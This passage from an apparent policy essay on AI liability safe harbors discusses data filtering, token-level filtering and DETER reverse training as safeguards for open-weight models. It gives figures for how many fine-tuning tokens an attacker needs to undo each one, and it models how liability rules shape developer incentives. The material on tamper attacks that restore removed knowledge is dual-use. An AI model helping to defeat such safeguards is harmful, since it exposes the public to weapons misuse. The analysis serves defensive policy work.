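Later work supports parts of this picture. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on specialized biological models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models. This is encouraging because larger models might have been better at working out what was missing. But Casper and colleagues cite a test in which data filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, so the details of the method matter.

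Removing whole documents can waste useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents and proposes filtering individual tokens instead.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the removed documents to train the model in reverse. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and after every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need before the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

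| Safeguard, in a model with about 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, plus reverse training (DETER) | 2.09 million |

DETER multiplied the attacker's work by 20, compared with 3 in the smallest model. It also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. 2.09 million tokens is still very little text, perhaps a few hundred research papers.

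An attacker could undo document filtering with 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million. The two experiments measured different things. A model may learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer difficult questions about their contents. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also smaller and had seen far less text, so matching the unfiltered version was easier. If a safe harbor required "tamper resistance" without naming a test, almost the same safeguard could therefore pass or fail depending on which measurement the developer chose.

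#### What a safe harbor for filters would do to open release

If the law protected any developer that supplied a filter with its model, an open-weight developer could qualify by including one that users can delete. It would gain immunity without hindering the people most likely to misuse the model. If the law instead required the filter to be running whenever anyone used the model, no open-weight developer could qualify.

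The second version would favor companies that keep their weights private. In the worked example, filters and repairs don't protect a downloaded model, so training is its developer's only option. At p = 0.2, training isn't worth the cost, and the developer expects to pay 4 in damages. A competitor with private weights pays 3 without a safe harbor and 1 with one for filters. The safe harbor therefore increases the competitor's advantage from 1 to 3.

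One could defend this result by arguing that a developer who gives up control of a dangerous product should pay for the consequences. But open-weight models also benefit people who never pay the developer. Casper and colleagues mention independent safety research and a wider distribution of power. A rule that pushed developers toward private weights would lose some of these benefits. It might also prevent less misuse than expected, since users could download a model from a developer in another country, which is the problem in Kraakman's third condition.

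The financial pressure may be weaker in practice because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. If that reduced the open-weight developer's p to 0.05, the developer would expect to pay only 1, the same as its protected competitor. It would then have no reason to train its model more safely, and the full harm of 20 would remain. Ramakrishnan's perverse incentive would still exist even though this developer had no safe harbor.

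The audited safe harbor isn't much better for open-weight models in this example, because training alone leaves harm of 8, above the limit of 5. A legislature that wanted to include these models could set a separate condition based on the weights. An independent laboratory would fine-tune the model on a specified dataset for a specified number of steps, and the developer would qualify if the model still failed a test of dangerous knowledge. The laboratory would need to keep part of the test secret and strengthen the fine-tuning attack as computing became cheaper. Such a condition could reward the training methods that O'Brien and colleagues and Glarou and Jaggi studied, but it would suit weapons risks much better than defamation or self-harm, for which removing knowledge is not a promising defense.
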